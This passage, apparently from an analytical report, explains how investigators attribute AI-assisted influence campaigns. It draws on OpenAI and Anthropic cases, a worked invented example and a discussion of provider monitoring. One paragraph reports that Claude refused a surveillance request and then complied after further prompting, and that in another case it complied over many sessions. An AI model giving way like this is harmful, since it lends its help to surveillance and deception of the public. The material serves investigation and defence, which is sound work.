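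In the Kenyan case, the tip came from OpenAI, which told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's service. The phrase suggests that OpenAI had acted against the operator before. Anthropic then found the user who was asking Claude for batches of posts. Many of the posts praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people, which is good evidence of intent to deceive.

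There is much less evidence about who was responsible. Anthropic thinks, based on the campaign's tone and hashtags, that it was Kenyan and "plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition. It does not know who the user was and found no evidence of government involvement. The user also advertised shops, which would fit a freelancer. Anthropic put the campaign in Category One of the Breakout Scale and wrote that it failed to reach any real people. A lack of visible reactions doesn't prove this, because people can read a post without responding.

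### False think tanks and journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an August 2026 investigation of AI-generated social media posts led to the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The posts promoted the institute's articles, and the institute published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. The ChatGPT users behind the posts wrote their instructions in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia.

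Separate evidence came from the institute's website, where OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Another article mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in several Slavic languages, including Russian, and Germans use that name for the coalition, so the article was probably a machine translation. The word suggests a Slavic-speaking author, but it isn't enough to identify a country or an employer.

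Outsiders could check some of these findings. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, found that the institute listed experts who had died before it was founded, and a living professor on the list said she had no connection with it. The Wayback Machine, a public web archive, showed nothing published on the site before October 2025, but OpenAI's sample included articles dated from September 2025. Either the archive missed some pages or the institute backdated the articles. Quiroz-Gutierrez also states that the site misattributed all 34 copied articles, whereas OpenAI reported false attribution for only some of them. Investigators should therefore check figures against the original report before repeating them.

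The institute insists that it is a legitimate think tank and argues that third parties' use of its name or publications is not evidence of cooperation. That argument is reasonable for unrelated accounts that shared its articles, but the operators' posts also appeared on accounts with the institute's name and logo. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. OpenAI's models did not generate the website's articles, so the company could not tell from its logs who had produced them.

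The evidence of control was better for the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in OpenAI's October 2026 report on false fronts. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the operators' updates for their bosses discussed wage scales, hiring and dismissals, so OpenAI judged it likely that the operators controlled the center. People who only followed the center's work would have had little reason to discuss its staff's pay.

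The center's employees in Latin America apparently didn't know that they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they did their research in good faith and wrote much of what the center published. A text detector would have correctly classified that work as human-written, and the employees would have passed proof-of-personhood checks. Neither test would have exposed the deception, which was about who employed them.

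The operators also used ChatGPT to create forged leaks and scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a specific organisation, but noted that the operators asked about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. This suggests a link to Politology, especially because Anthropic had linked the Central African operation to it a month earlier. However, rivals and job applicants might also ask about an organisation.

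The same report covered an Iranian operation in which seven invented journalists placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI thought it resembled an operation for hire but named no one as responsible. The table shows that some conclusions are much firmer than others within the same case.

| Case | Firmest conclusion | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A Russian speaker covertly directed political content at a local station | Whether Russia's foreign intelligence service was in charge |
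| Kenya | One user produced posts that imitated grassroots support | Who the user was, and who paid |
| Burke Institute | The accounts promoting it very likely originated in Russia | How the operators, the institute and its representatives in Israel were connected |
| Social Research Center | Russian operators likely controlled it | Whether they worked for Politology |
| Invented journalists | The accounts behind them appeared to originate in Iran | Who ran or commissioned the work |

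Words such as "likely" are hard to compare unless a company attaches numbers to them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts as "likely originating from China". Readers can tell that this is weaker than "very likely", but not how much weaker.

Claims that two operations are connected need the same caution. In another case, an account posted images of the Philippine president that a different Chinese-origin operation had already shared. OpenAI said this was not enough to conclusively establish a connection, which is sensible because anyone can copy a public image.

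Leaks can provide evidence that companies lack, particularly about money. Hackers published files from the devices of John Mark Dougan, an American in Russia who is widely considered the architect of the influence operation Storm-1516. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* that the files confirm that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Russian think tank with government ties, financed his work. Payments are much stronger evidence of responsibility than shared political views. But hackers can forge files or leave some out, so investigators need to compare samples of the files with independent records.

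### A procedure, with an invented case

Suppose the town of Marren is about to vote on selling its port. Sixty accounts and three news sites oppose the sale, and a journalist suspects that a rival port company is behind them.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** This comes first because platforms delete accounts and operators edit their sites. After OpenAI's report, for example, the Burke Institute changed the named author of one copied article. The journalist saves 2,400 posts with their addresses, times and account numbers, archives the three sites, and records a hash of each file so that others can check for later changes. She also saves posts from 60 accounts that support the sale, for comparison.
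2. **Test for coordination.** Forty-eight accounts repeatedly share links that almost nobody else has shared, often within two minutes of one another. The other 12 post identical text, which at first looks more suspicious. Then she finds that text on the dockworkers' union's website, with a request to copy it, and removes those 12 from the case. The accounts that support the sale show no similar pattern.
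3. **Check the claims.** The campaign relies on a "leaked memo" that plans 900 redundancies. The buyer's public filing gives a figure of 300, and the memo's letterhead has an address that the buyer left years earlier, so the memo is probably forged. Another of the campaign's claims, that the buyer closed a port abroad, is true.
4. **Look for provenance.** A model provider's detector finds a watermark in most of the long articles on two of the sites, and a style-based detector also flags them. The union's Polish leaflet has the same watermark because the union used the model to translate it. The accounts' posts are too short to test individually, and pooling them gives no clear result.
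5. **Estimate reach.** Nearly all the shares come from the 48 accounts themselves. But a local radio station read out the memo as news, which puts the campaign in Category Four of the Breakout Scale. The journalist can't tell how many listeners believed it.
6. **Consider innocent explanations.** The accounts might belong to real residents who use one scheduling tool, and the sites might be a publisher's open experiment. She looks for an organiser who says so publicly and asks the accounts and sites for comment. Nobody replies, and she can find no trace of the sites' nine named reporters outside the sites.
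7. **Look for the actor.** A marketing agency registered all three sites. The rival port company is one of its clients, but it has 30 others, including a hotel group that also opposes the sale.

She can then grade each claim separately. "High" means at least two different kinds of evidence agree and the obvious innocent explanations have failed. "Moderate" means the evidence favours the claim, but a plausible alternative remains. "Low" means other explanations fit the evidence about as well.

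| Claim | Confidence | Main reason | What could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 48 accounts and three sites are coordinated | High | Rare shared links, close timing and untraceable reporters | A public organiser who explains the pattern |
| AI wrote or processed articles on two sites | High | Watermarks, supported by a second detector | A fault in the watermark detector |
| AI wrote the accounts' posts | Low | Inconclusive tests | The operators' drafts, or a provider's logs |
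| The marketing agency ran the sites | Moderate | It registered all three | Proof that it only sold the domains |
| The rival port company commissioned the campaign | Low | It has a motive and uses the agency | Payment records, or a brief that names it |

The journalist has good grounds to report that the accounts and sites worked together to spread a memo that is probably forged, and that the agency registered the sites. But the headline "Rival company runs AI campaign" would present two weakly supported claims as fact. She also cannot say that several AI agents ran the campaign, because she has only its public traces.

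### The limits and costs of provider monitoring

If the marketing agency had run an open-weight model privately, investigators would have had to rely on evidence from platforms, payments, leaks and seized equipment. Providers might therefore report fewer campaigns only because operators had moved to private models.

Even operators who use commercial models may do only part of their work with them. Providers can also miss what happens on their own services. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed unevenly in its surveillance cases. In one, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting, and in another it complied over many sessions.

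To find a few operators, a company has to scan everyone's conversations, including questions about illnesses and legal trouble. Dissidents may also use chatbots to draft or translate their work. Suppose that influence campaigns run 1,000 of a service's 100 million accounts, and that an automated monitor flags 90% of those accounts and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 campaign accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones. If staff reviewed every flag, they would open about 111 innocent people's accounts for each campaign account they found. A narrower search, such as one for repeated batches of posts with instructions to hide coordination, would intrude on fewer people but miss more of the careful operators.

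The Kenyan case shows that sharing tips between companies can stop an operator from switching services unnoticed, but it can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flags an activist and passes on the name, the activist may lose access to several services at once. A company that receives a tip should therefore look for its own evidence before it bans anyone, as Anthropic did in Kenya.

Outsiders mostly have to trust a company's description of its logs. OpenAI did not name the outlets that published the Iranian operation's articles, so readers can't check its count or examine the articles. Anthropic's report on LKM Company's network is easier to check because it includes a sample of the sites and their shared hosting identifier. Companies also have a commercial interest in publicising cases that make their safeguards look effective. A confidential auditor could reduce this problem by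 examining a random sample of case files, including cases the company closed without acting.

### The proposed AI Influence Observatory

Schroeder and colleagues, in the *Science* article on swarms, propose combining these separate records through an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and multilateral institutions. It would set common standards for evidence, collect narrowly defined data in ways that protect users' privacy, and give approved researchers a secure place to analyse them. Whistleblowers, journalists and civil-society groups would contribute evidence that technical data can't provide. An impartial international body could investigate severe cross-border incidents and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use to support penalties.

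The proposal raises several objections:

- **Political control.** Schroeder and colleagues note that domestic politicians are often among the main sources of manipulation and may resist rules that constrain them. The article describes a network of independent groups but later calls on governments to launch it. A government that funds the observatory could press it to ignore the governing party's campaigns.
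- **Penalties.** The article says the observatory should not impose "top-down reputational penalties". But a verified report that named a company or state would damage its reputation, and might lead to sanctions. Anyone the observatory accused would therefore need a chance to see the evidence and reply.
- **Shared errors.** If ten members all rely on one provider's list of suspect accounts, their agreement adds little. The observatory would have to record where each piece of evidence came from.
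- **Missing evidence.** An observatory couldn't collect logs that don't exist, so operators with private models would still be hard to identify.
- **Speed.** A careful international investigation could easily finish after the election it concerned.

Parts of such a system already exist. The EU launched the European Digital Media Observatory in 2020 to connect fact-checkers and researchers, and in 2023 civil-society groups founded the FIMI-ISAC to share information about foreign manipulation. Model providers also exchange tips. But these arrangements don't give outside investigators a general right to examine providers' logs, nor are they the international investigative body that the article proposes. This work also carries political risk. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied influence operations in the United States, lost much of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional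 investigation.

### When publicity helps a weak campaign

People running a deceptive campaign can use its exposure as evidence of success. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) examines hacked correspondence about Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that passes off invented stories as the work of real foreign news outlets. Staff collected reposts of their stories, along with attempts to debunk them, in a folder for Russia's Presidential Administration. A debunking could therefore help the staff show their employer that people had noticed their work. Lyndell reports, however, that the team has had more failures than successes.

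The folder may also include work that wasn't Doppelgänger's. It contained the false story that Ukraine's president had bought yachts, which American politicians repeated. But that story had appeared in English on DC Weekly, a site that Dougan founded, and his funding came from a different organisation. The two operations may have cooperated, or Doppelgänger's staff may have taken credit for someone else's success.

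People can also exaggerate a campaign's power without help from its operators. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts then claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian-run accounts in Western political communities, and six of them drew 6.3 million views.

Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* tested the claim. The most-cited chart showed automated web traffic from Yandex's network, which comes mostly from its search engine, and did not count social media accounts. Communities around Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a German far-right party, published 40,365 posts on the Sunday in question, compared with 42,040 a week earlier. This 4% fall was well within the normal range, since Sunday totals had risen or fallen by as much as 38% over the previous 11 weeks. Russian accounts could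 still have been active, because they need not depend on Yandex. But the rumour made Russian influence look larger than the evidence supported and encouraged people to dismiss real AfD supporters as bots.

Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion and distrust. Publicity can also affect how successful a campaign appears. OpenAI rated the Russian operation in Latin America Category Five, and Johnson links the high rating partly to fact-checks and official denials. Such responses show that a story attracted attention, but they can also introduce it to people who had never heard it. Bolivia's government still had good reason to deny that it was about to cut off La Paz's water, because the rumour could have caused panic during protests.

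Silence can therefore do harm too, and the best response depends on who has already seen the material. In Marren, the radio station had broadcast the memo, so a public correction would reach some of the people it misled. The three websites had few readers, so the journalist could list them in a technical appendix instead of linking to them in the story. She should also report that hardly anyone outside the network shared its posts. When the targets are a few identifiable people, as when accounts impersonated an Iranian activist and wrote to his contacts, a private warning can protect them without publicising the campaign.
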